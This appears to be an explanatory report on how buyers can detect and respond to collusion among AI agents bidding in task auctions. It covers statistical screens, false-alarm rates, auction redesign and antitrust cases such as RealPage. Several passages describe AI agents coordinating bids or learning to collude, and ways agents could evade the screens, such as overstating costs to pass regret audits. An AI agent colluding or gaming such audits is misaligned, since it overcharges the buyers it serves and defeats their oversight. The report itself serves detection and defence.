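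All the firms that bid in those rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. Honest outsiders make the pattern harder to detect. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) report in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* that accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% in a study of tenders that included them. One remedy, from *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), is to calculate the measures for every subgroup of bidders in a tender, which raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points. Another is to classify groups of firms instead of tenders. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) does this with groups of three, and its models were right 92% to 95% of the time on data from Okinawa, Japan.

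Imhof, Viklund and Huber link tenders that share bidders, so that suspicious bids in one tender raise suspicion about the others. The strength of a link is the number of bidders the two tenders share divided by the number of different bidders across the two, and the link weakens as the time between the tenders grows. If A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in the next, the strength is 3/5. A buyer of AI work should count operators, not agent names, as the bidders.

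The researchers tested a model on each market after training it only on the others. Accuracy averaged 91% across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, and 84% after they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden. Some of the labels are uncertain, because Japan's competition authority established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets. In a Californian market where nobody had found a cartel, the model classified 94% to 99% of tenders as competitive, which suggests that false alarms are rare when the bidders are builders.

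The model did badly on a US milk market, where collusion had hardly changed the distribution of bids. Aaltio, Buri and colleagues (2023) tried two methods on two Nordic asphalt cartels. One detected both cartels, while Huber and Imhof's method found a significantly higher probability of collusion in only one. AI agents' bids are likely to differ from the training data much more than Nordic road builders' bids do. A buyer could create its own examples by telling some agents to collude in practice auctions, but agents that learn to collude by themselves might bid differently.

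### Losing bids that ignore costs

A losing bid from an honest firm should reflect what the job would have cost it. In 1993, the economists Robert Porter and J. Douglas Zona used this idea to study highway contracts on Long Island, New York. Measures of cost helped explain the ranking of bids from competing firms, but not the ranking of losing bids from firms in a bidding ring.

A buyer of AI work can estimate costs from token use on test tasks. However, the models that Bai and colleagues tested were poor at forecasting their own token use, so even an honest agent's losing bids may bear little relation to its actual costs. Comparing an agent's losing bids with its cost forecasts on unpaid tasks is safer. If the forecasts rise with the length of the task but the losing bids don't, forecasting error can't explain the difference. An operator can still beat this test by having the agents chosen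 to lose bid 1.3 times their true cost estimates, so that their bids track those estimates exactly but still lose.

Bajari and Ye (2003) developed two tests of whether bids are consistent with competition and applied them to road seal-coating contracts. Both start by predicting each bid from public facts about the job and the firm. For the independence test, the buyer subtracts the prediction from each actual bid and checks whether two firms' remainders are correlated. For the exchangeability test, the buyer checks whether two firms respond to costs in the same way. If firm A raises its bid by $1.10 for every extra dollar of cost and firm B by only $0.20, swapping their costs wouldn't swap their bids, so the pair fails the test.

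*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applies both tests to a cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino that rigged every road contract from 1999 to 2005. Every pair of firms was colluding, but 89% of pairs passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. When Imhof limited the independence test to contracts that one member of the pair had won while the other submitted a deliberately losing bid, 69% of pairs failed. A buyer should therefore run the independence test separately on auctions that one of the two agents won.

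Honest AI agents fail the independence test whenever the buyer's records leave out something that all the bidders noticed, such as a misleading bug report. The threshold that Xu and colleagues needed to avoid flagging too many lawful pairs of Ethereum builders shows how large this problem can be. The exchangeability test is even less reliable, because two honest agents on different models may read the same task differently and fail, while two colluding copies of one model may respond identically and pass.

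### Winners with no close rivals

If a winner could regularly have asked for more without losing, it was either a poor bidder or protected from competition. Suppose an agent wins first-price auctions by asking for 95 dollars, and the next-lowest ask is never below 98. By asking for 97, it would have won the same jobs and earned 2 dollars more on each. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes this pattern in Japanese public works, where losing bids just above the winning bid were surprisingly rare. A 2022 test by Chassang, Kawai and their co-authors estimates how many auctions must have been uncompetitive to explain the missing bids, and allows firms' costs and information to change over time in any way.

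The test works only if competitive bidders notice profitable changes to their bids, and some AI agents don't, as GPT-4o's large errors in first-price laboratory auctions showed. An agent that can't see the losing bids may also never learn that it could have asked for more. Before treating missing bids as evidence of collusion, a buyer should check whether the agent also asks for less than it could have won with when it bids against simulated rivals. The test doesn't apply to second-price auctions, because the winner's ask doesn't affect its pay there. Colluding bidders can defeat the test by placing one losing bid just above the winner's, although that makes it easier for the loser to break the agreement and win.

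Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022) looked at Japanese auctions in which every first-round bid exceeded a secret reserve price, so the firms bid again. Two competing firms that almost tied in the first round should each have had about an even chance of bidding lower in the second. In data from 2003 to 2005, the firm that bid lowest in the first round stayed lowest more than 95% of the time, even when the first round was nearly tied. The second-lowest and third-lowest firms swapped places about half the time. This suggests that the firms had agreed on a winner but didn't care how the losers ranked.

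Honest agents can also keep the same rank if they set prices by a fixed formula. If two agents ask for $100 and $101 and both cut their asks by 5%, the new asks are $95 and $95.95, so the order stays the same. But a fixed formula would also preserve the order of the second and third agents. A buyer should therefore compare how often the winner changes with how often the second and third agents swap places. It is suspicious if the winner never changes while the losers often swap. If no rank ever changes, the agents may only be using formulas.

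Near-ties also help separate collusion from real cost advantages. An agent that worked on a company's software last month may have saved notes that make the next job cheaper, so it will win often without colluding. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, the two groups should be alike, because small differences in bids decided who won.

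In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed that each would keep serving the same school districts. Chassang and Kawai's chart shows that roughly 80% of the dairies that narrowly won a contract there had held the previous one, compared with 20% of those that narrowly lost. Elsewhere in Ohio, the shares were about 50% and 43%. For one-off projects, they compare how many contracts the narrow winners and narrow losers had won in the previous 90 days. If the narrow winners had consistently won fewer, the firms may be taking turns.

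This comparison suits AI auctions well because it doesn't require accurate cost data, but the buyer must break exact ties at random. Agents on the same model often choose the same round number. If the buyer breaks these ties in favor of the agent with the better record, close winners will have better records than close losers even without collusion. In an auction that ranks bids by surplus, the buyer should look for near-ties in surplus rather than price.

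A single operator with several agents can evade both near-tie tests more easily than a ring of separate operators can. It earns the same profit whichever of its agents wins, so it can pick the winner at random each time. Ring members who did this would have to trust one another to even out the profits later.

### Groups that steer an average

Average-bid auctions give a group of bidders a reason to submit bids that can't win, since those bids move the average that decides the winner. In the Italian example described earlier, ten firms offered discounts of 5, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 20 and 40%, and the firm that offered 16% won. Suppose the firms that offered 13, 14, 15 and 16% form a group, and all but the first lower their discounts to 6%. After the buyer drops the highest and lowest discounts, the average falls from 13.9% to 10.5%. The second average, which covers only the remaining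 discounts above the first average, falls from 16.25% to 14%, so the firm that offered 13% wins. On a 100-dollar contract, the buyer pays 87 dollars instead of 84.

Conley and Decarolis (2016) developed tests for this kind of coordination. The tests check whether a suspected group enters auctions together and shifts the average bid more than groups of comparable firms would. They did well on auctions in Turin, where a court case had already revealed which firms worked together.

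A buyer of AI work is unlikely to use an average-bid auction, but it faces the same problem whenever it calculates a benchmark from the bids. If it sets next month's reserve price from this month's average ask, a group can raise the reserve by submitting high asks it expects to lose. In a test for collusion, the comparison groups must use the same base models as the suspects. Otherwise, honest copies of one model will look like colluders, because they tend to bid high or low together. An operator can also weaken the test by spreading the bids meant to move the benchmark across many new names.

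### Auditing an agent's regret

A regulator or marketplace can use an agent's bidding data to check whether the agent was trying to compete. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test based on regret, the extra profit an agent could have made by choosing differently. The paper studies sellers that post prices, but the calculation also works for asks in a first-price auction.

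The test uses calibrated regret, which considers each price the agent charged separately. In the earlier example, two agents with costs of 70 dollars share the jobs at a price of 100, and each earns 15 dollars per auction on average. Either could have earned 29 by asking for 99 whenever it asked for 100, so each has a calibrated regret of 14 dollars per auction and fails the test. The calculation keeps the rival's recorded asks fixed, so the possibility that the rival would have retaliated doesn't reduce an agent's regret.

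An agent can pass the audit by overstating its cost. If it claims a cost of 98 dollars, its average profit appears to be 1 dollar at an ask of either 100 or 99, so its calculated regret falls to zero. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms that algorithms can pass this way. An auditor of AI agents can partly guard against this by comparing the claimed cost with token receipts.

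The original audit worked only for algorithms that sometimes tried every possible price. The refined version drops this requirement by calculating the highest regret consistent with the data. The paper also explains that a simpler test, which checks only whether one fixed price would have done better throughout, is too weak because a rival can manipulate algorithms that pass only this test into charging high prices.

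These regret audits work poorly in truthful auctions. When one operator holds back its second-best agent, the agent it enters still bids honestly, so it has no regret and passes. The losing seller in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions also passes, because no ask would have earned it a profit, although its high asks make the buyer overpay. Xu and colleagues add that honest but erratic bidders have some regret. An auditor that sets the threshold high enough to pass them will also pass bidders who secretly match their random variations.

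### From flagged auctions to suspects

COMCO began developing its screening tool in 2008, partly to depend less on informants. It wanted a simple method that used only data a public buyer already had. Asking firms for more data would have warned them and given them time to destroy evidence.

Theory doesn't determine how low a CV must be to be suspicious, so Imhof, Karagök and Rutz based their cutoff on earlier cases. In Ticino, the CV had averaged 3% during the cartel and 9.8% afterwards. In Aargau, another canton, it had averaged 6% during a looser cartel. The economists flagged contracts with a CV of at most 6% and a relative distance above 1, which came to 80 of the 282. A stricter rule, with cutoffs of 3% and 1.3, flagged 38. Under both rules, the same 17 of the 138 firms had bid on at least a tenth of the flagged contracts.

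The economists then checked which of these firms regularly bid together, whether the suspicious contracts came from one region, and whether the firms took turns winning. COMCO, the Swiss competition authority, opened an investigation in 2013 and penalised eight firms in 2016, though four appealed. A buyer of AI work can follow the same steps, using task types instead of regions. It should also compare auctions only with similar ones. Most of the flagged Swiss contracts were open only to invited firms, so the economists had to check that the invitation process didn't explain the close bids.

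Authorities in Brazil have used similar screens on regional petrol markets, and authorities in Mexico have used them on drug purchases. The OECD workshop summary recommends screens mainly for following up complaints from customers or rivals, since no authority can study every market. A suspicious result may lead to closer investigation and prompt a firm to confess in return for leniency. In the United States, such confessions remain the leading source of evidence that prosecutors can use against cartels, according to Chassang and Kawai.

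### How many alarms are false

A screen's accuracy can give a misleading idea of how many of its alarms are right. About half of Huber and Imhof's tenders were rigged, but in most markets the share is probably much lower. Write π for the share of auctions that are rigged, d for the share of rigged auctions that the screen flags, and f for the share of honest auctions that it flags. The share of alarms that are false is

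(1 − π)f / [πd + (1 − π)f].

Huber and Imhof's models estimated the probability of collusion in each tender. When the researchers flagged only tenders above 0.7, they caught about 70% of the rigged ones and wrongly flagged about 10% of the honest ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 auctions.

| Share of auctions rigged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
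| 50% | 350 | 50 | 13% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 56% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 73% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 93% |

If 5% of auctions are rigged, lowering the combined model's threshold to 0.5 would catch six or seven more rigged auctions but wrongly flag about 48 more honest ones.

A buyer can do much better by investigating only bidders that the screen flags repeatedly. Suppose it watches 1,000 separate groups of agents for 20 auctions each, 50 of the groups collude, and it investigates any group flagged at least eight times. If the flags are independent, it will almost certainly catch all 50 colluding groups and can expect to investigate fewer than one honest group.

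That calculation is unreliable when agents share a model, because the same innocent cause can trigger alarms repeatedly. Suppose 100 of the honest groups each consist of agents that run on one base model and have nearly equal costs, and the screen flags them 43% of the time, as in the earlier example of closely bunched bids. About 69 of those groups will have at least eight alarms. The buyer will investigate more honest groups than colluding ones, and watching more auctions will make this worse.

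The buyer can reduce false alarms by running its own control agents on the same base models as the bidders, with separate prompts and no reward for joint profit. It has them bid on past tasks, calculates each screen for groups of them, and sets the threshold to flag, say, 1% of these groups. It needs to repeat the control runs after every major model update. The controls can't reproduce operators' private prompts and tools, which will usually make real bids differ from one another more than control bids do. The threshold may therefore be too lenient, and some rings will go undetected.

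Testing every pair of bidders creates many false alarms even with a well-chosen threshold. Forty bidders form 780 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs will produce about 39 false alarms if nobody is colluding. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the buyer can divide 5% by 780 and flag only pairs that are more similar than all but 0.0064% of honest pairs. Estimating that cutoff directly takes tens of thousands of control pairs, so a buyer with fewer should use the pairwise test only on groups that another screen has already flagged.

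## What to do when bids look coordinated

An alarm from a screen is a reason to run more tests, but it is not enough to conclude that anyone has colluded. If 5% of auctions are rigged, then with the error rates in the last section, a flagged auction has a 27% chance of being rigged. *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, describes the CMA's own screens as one part of the evidence and not a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

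A second alarm from a test with the same error rates would raise the chance to 72%, but only if the two tests' mistakes have different causes. If a shared base model can trigger both tests, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. The buyer should choose tests that each rule out a different innocent explanation.

### Testing the innocent explanations

The buyer can first check for shared costs, because this needs only its own records. Suppose four agents all raise their asks from 40 to 48 dollars in the same week, and tokens made up 20 dollars of each agent's cost. A 40% rise in their provider's token price would explain the whole increase, but a 10% rise would explain only 2 of the 8 dollars. Operators may also buy the same bidding software. This can produce similar bids without any contact between operators, but it is a legal concern if the software uses one operator's private bids to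 advise another.

Next, the buyer asks each operator who owns it, which other bidders it controls, which base model it uses, and what software and data it uses to set its bids. Asking can alert colluding bidders, so a buyer that suspects a deliberate agreement should first save its records and finish the tests that don't need the operators' cooperation. The buyer also needs a right to the answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments with agreed rules from open networks that nobody governs. A marketplace with agreed rules can make disclosure a condition of joining, but a buyer on an open network can only refuse to hire operators that don't answer.

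The buyer can also require a certificate of independent bidding, a signed statement that the bidder set its price without consulting rivals. For AI agents, the statement has to cover the software too. The *Final Judgment* (2026) in a case about rent-setting software, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, offers a model. If the property manager Greystar uses certain outside pricing products, it must get the vendor to certify that they meet the judgment's limits on using other landlords' private data, both in operation and in training. Greystar also may not agree with rivals, even tacitly, to use a particular product.

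An operator in a task auction could sign a similar statement about its bidding software. A false statement would give the buyer a contract claim that doesn't depend on competition law. But an operator could sign truthfully even if its agent had learned by itself to keep prices high. The CMA advises businesses to test how pricing models respond to differently worded prompts and to include explicit instructions against collusion. A buyer can ask for the results of these tests.

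The buyer then auctions more tasks of the same kind and adds an agent from another provider to some of the auctions, chosen at random. Suppose the buyer pays the lowest ask, and honest asks are spread evenly between 60 and 100 dollars. With four honest bidders, the average price is 68 dollars, and an honest outsider lowers it to about 67. If the four instead collude to keep their lowest ask at 95, the outsider lowers the average price to about 80. Ten auctions with the outsider and ten without are usually enough to tell a 1-dollar drop from a 15-dollar one. The outsider must be willing to do the work at the price it asks, since otherwise the buyer is using a fake bid. A large drop shows that the suspects' prices were too high, but not that they agreed on them.

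The outsider may make the same mistake as the suspects, because models from different providers often misjudge the same tasks. To check for this, the buyer can have its own agent do some of the work and use the results to calculate a break-even price. If an attempt costs 16 dollars, succeeds 80% of the time and carries a 20-dollar penalty for failure, the break-even price is (16 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 25 dollars. If the suspects ask for about 27 dollars, any coordination is costing the buyer little, and the buyer can stop investigating. If they ask for 60 dollars, they are either charging far too much or paying for something the buyer has missed, such as licensed data.

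### Changes that need no proof

A buyer can change its auction without deciding whether anyone colluded, but some changes cost it more than collusion would. In the earlier example, agents A, B and C have surpluses of 60, 50 and 20 dollars on a 100-dollar task. Suppose A and B run on the same base model. The table shows what the buyer keeps on average under the surplus-based rule if A and B compete, and if B stays out to help A.

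| Change | A and B compete | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $20 |
| One bid per base model | $20 | $20 |
| Exclude A and B | $0 | $0 |
| Reserve of $45 | $50 | $45 |
| Assign the task to A for $45 on success | $49.50 | $49.50 |

**Limits per base model.** Allowing only one bid per base model removes B's bid, which is what a ring of A and B would do anyway. The buyer loses 30 dollars if the agents were competing and gains nothing if they were colluding. If the buyer picks the permitted bidder at random, it also loses A, the best agent, half the time. A limit per operator has the same weakness when one operator owns both agents, although it does stop the tricks with extra names described earlier.

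The limit could also leave very few bidders. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports in its opinion *AI agents* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the AI agents market. The OECD notes that most firms rely on a few providers instead of building their own models. Inviting an extra bidder from another provider is safer than removing one that shares a model with another bidder.

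**Exclusion.** Excluding both suspects leaves C without a rival, so the buyer keeps nothing. Even a perfectly chosen reserve of 20 dollars would leave the buyer no better off than it was with the ring. Exclusion makes sense only if other good agents are available or the threat of it deters future rings.

A **reserve price** of 45 dollars recovers most of the loss and costs nothing if A and B compete. But, as before, a reserve above A's surplus leaves the task undone.

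**Direct assignment.** The buyer could stop running auctions for a few weeks and offer A 45 dollars for success. A would make 10.50 dollars on average, so it has reason to accept. The offer works because the buyer in this example knows A's chance of success and cost, which an auction is meant to reveal. If the attempt cost A 50 dollars, A would refuse. Direct assignment also shuts out newcomers and produces no new bids that could show whether the coordination has ended. The buyer can limit both problems by setting an end date and continuing to auction a random share of the tasks.

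Hiding winning bids makes it harder for a bidding ring to detect members who break its agreement, but some simple learning agents need to see those bids to learn to compete. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in competition rules, where loose rules can help cartels and strict ones can block legitimate cooperation.

A delay can reduce the conflict. In the earlier example of two firms that share contracts at 100 dollars, a cheat earns almost twice its usual profit until its partner finds out. If that takes k auctions, and d is again the weight on the next auction's income, the ring holds when

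d^k ≥ 0.5.

Publishing winning prices ten auctions late raises the lowest d that sustains the ring from 0.5 to 0.93, and learning agents still receive every price. The delay does nothing if a ring member can work out from its own losses that its partner cheated, which is easy when there are no outside bidders.

### When coordination becomes illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement between separate parties. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, for example by telling one another what they plan to bid.

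Parallel conduct alone is usually lawful under both. Rivals that face the same token prices often raise their bids at the same time, and a firm that sees a competitor's public price can hardly ignore it. By contrast, the CMA describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The software didn't change the legal question, because people had made the agreement.

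In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may also be able to remedy harmful coordination after a market investigation, without showing that the firms reached any understanding. A buyer with good evidence of coordination can therefore report it without proof of an agreement. The CMA also pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and a firm that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm can now apply for leniency.

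Antitrust law usually treats bidders with the same owner as one firm. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under section 1 of the Sherman Act. EU law also generally treats companies under one controlling owner as a single undertaking. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that antitrust law protects "independent centers of decisionmaking", and two agents with one owner don't have independent interests. The Greystar judgment similarly allows some private data to pass between properties that share an owner.

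An operator that owns both A and B can therefore usually keep B from competing with A without breaking cartel law, although the buyer loses as much as it would to a bidding ring. The buyer has to protect itself through its own auction rules. If those rules require operators to declare common ownership, an operator that hides it breaks its contract.

### When a shared supplier becomes the hub

Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier without contacting one another directly. In this hub-and-spoke arrangement, the firms give private information to the supplier (the hub), which uses it to influence their prices.

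The US Department of Justice made this kind of argument against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to competing landlords. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed with a proposed settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge, claims that landlords unlawfully shared current, private lease data through RealPage. It also claims that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its prices by using the software as designed, knowing its likely effect. The settlement would let the government inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software. Willow Bridge would also have to accept a monitor if it used an outside product without a suitable certificate.

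RealPage itself settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data in real-time pricing and to train certain AI only on data at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

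Renters' class actions have also ended in settlements, which a federal court in Tennessee has approved, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Because the parties settled the federal and class cases, those courts never ruled on whether the landlords had broken the law. Other claims continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states argues the federal deal doesn't end its case. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in Washington, DC, has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027.

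In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, rejected their claim in August 2025. The software licences left each hotel free to set prices by its own judgment (Inside Class Actions, 2025). Rivals don't break section 1 just by separately adopting similar tools, according to Baker McKenzie's (2025) summary of the decision. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place but does not make it binding nationwide (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

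California has since regulated shared pricing algorithms through Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term (quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke). Alston & Bird (2025) notes that competitor data includes public data, so a shared bidding tool that reads published winning bids could qualify. The law prohibits using or distributing such a tool as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. Using one isn't illegal by itself. Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' private data.

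AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. So operators whose agents bid alike may have to defend themselves in California over evidence that would not get a case started in federal court. The plaintiff must still show that an agreement is plausible and eventually prove it.

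### What nobody has decided about a shared base model

Competition authorities have begun to discuss AI agents, mostly as a future risk. The CMA says that agents told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate without any human intending it. France's authority warned in July 2026 that algorithmic collusion could arise if agents took part in price negotiations, though it said its opinion does not prejudge enforcement action. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, UK regulators are examining conduct that includes agents coordinating bids or exchanging price signals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that US federal agencies were still updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in July 2026.

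Current investigations concern shared data. In March 2026, the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had exchanged sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. That is more like the RealPage cases than a case where operators separately rent a language model.

As of early December 2026, no court or competition authority has decided whether such operators break the law when their agents keep prices up only because they run on the same base model. Nor has any decided whether a provider becomes a hub if it knows its model tends to bid high, or whether an operator becomes responsible once it notices the pattern and leaves its agent running.

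Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) identifies three issues in the cases so far: whether competitors agreed to use the same program, how far they relied on it, and how much private information they shared through it. Operators that each chose a popular model for its quality have a good argument that they made no such agreement. Their reliance on the model is harder to defend than that of the Las Vegas hotels, whose staff could reject a recommended price, because an autonomous agent may submit its bid before any person sees it. Whether they share private information depends on what the provider does with their bid records. If it trains the model on them, one operator's private bids could influence another's prices, and the arrangement would look much more like RealPage's.
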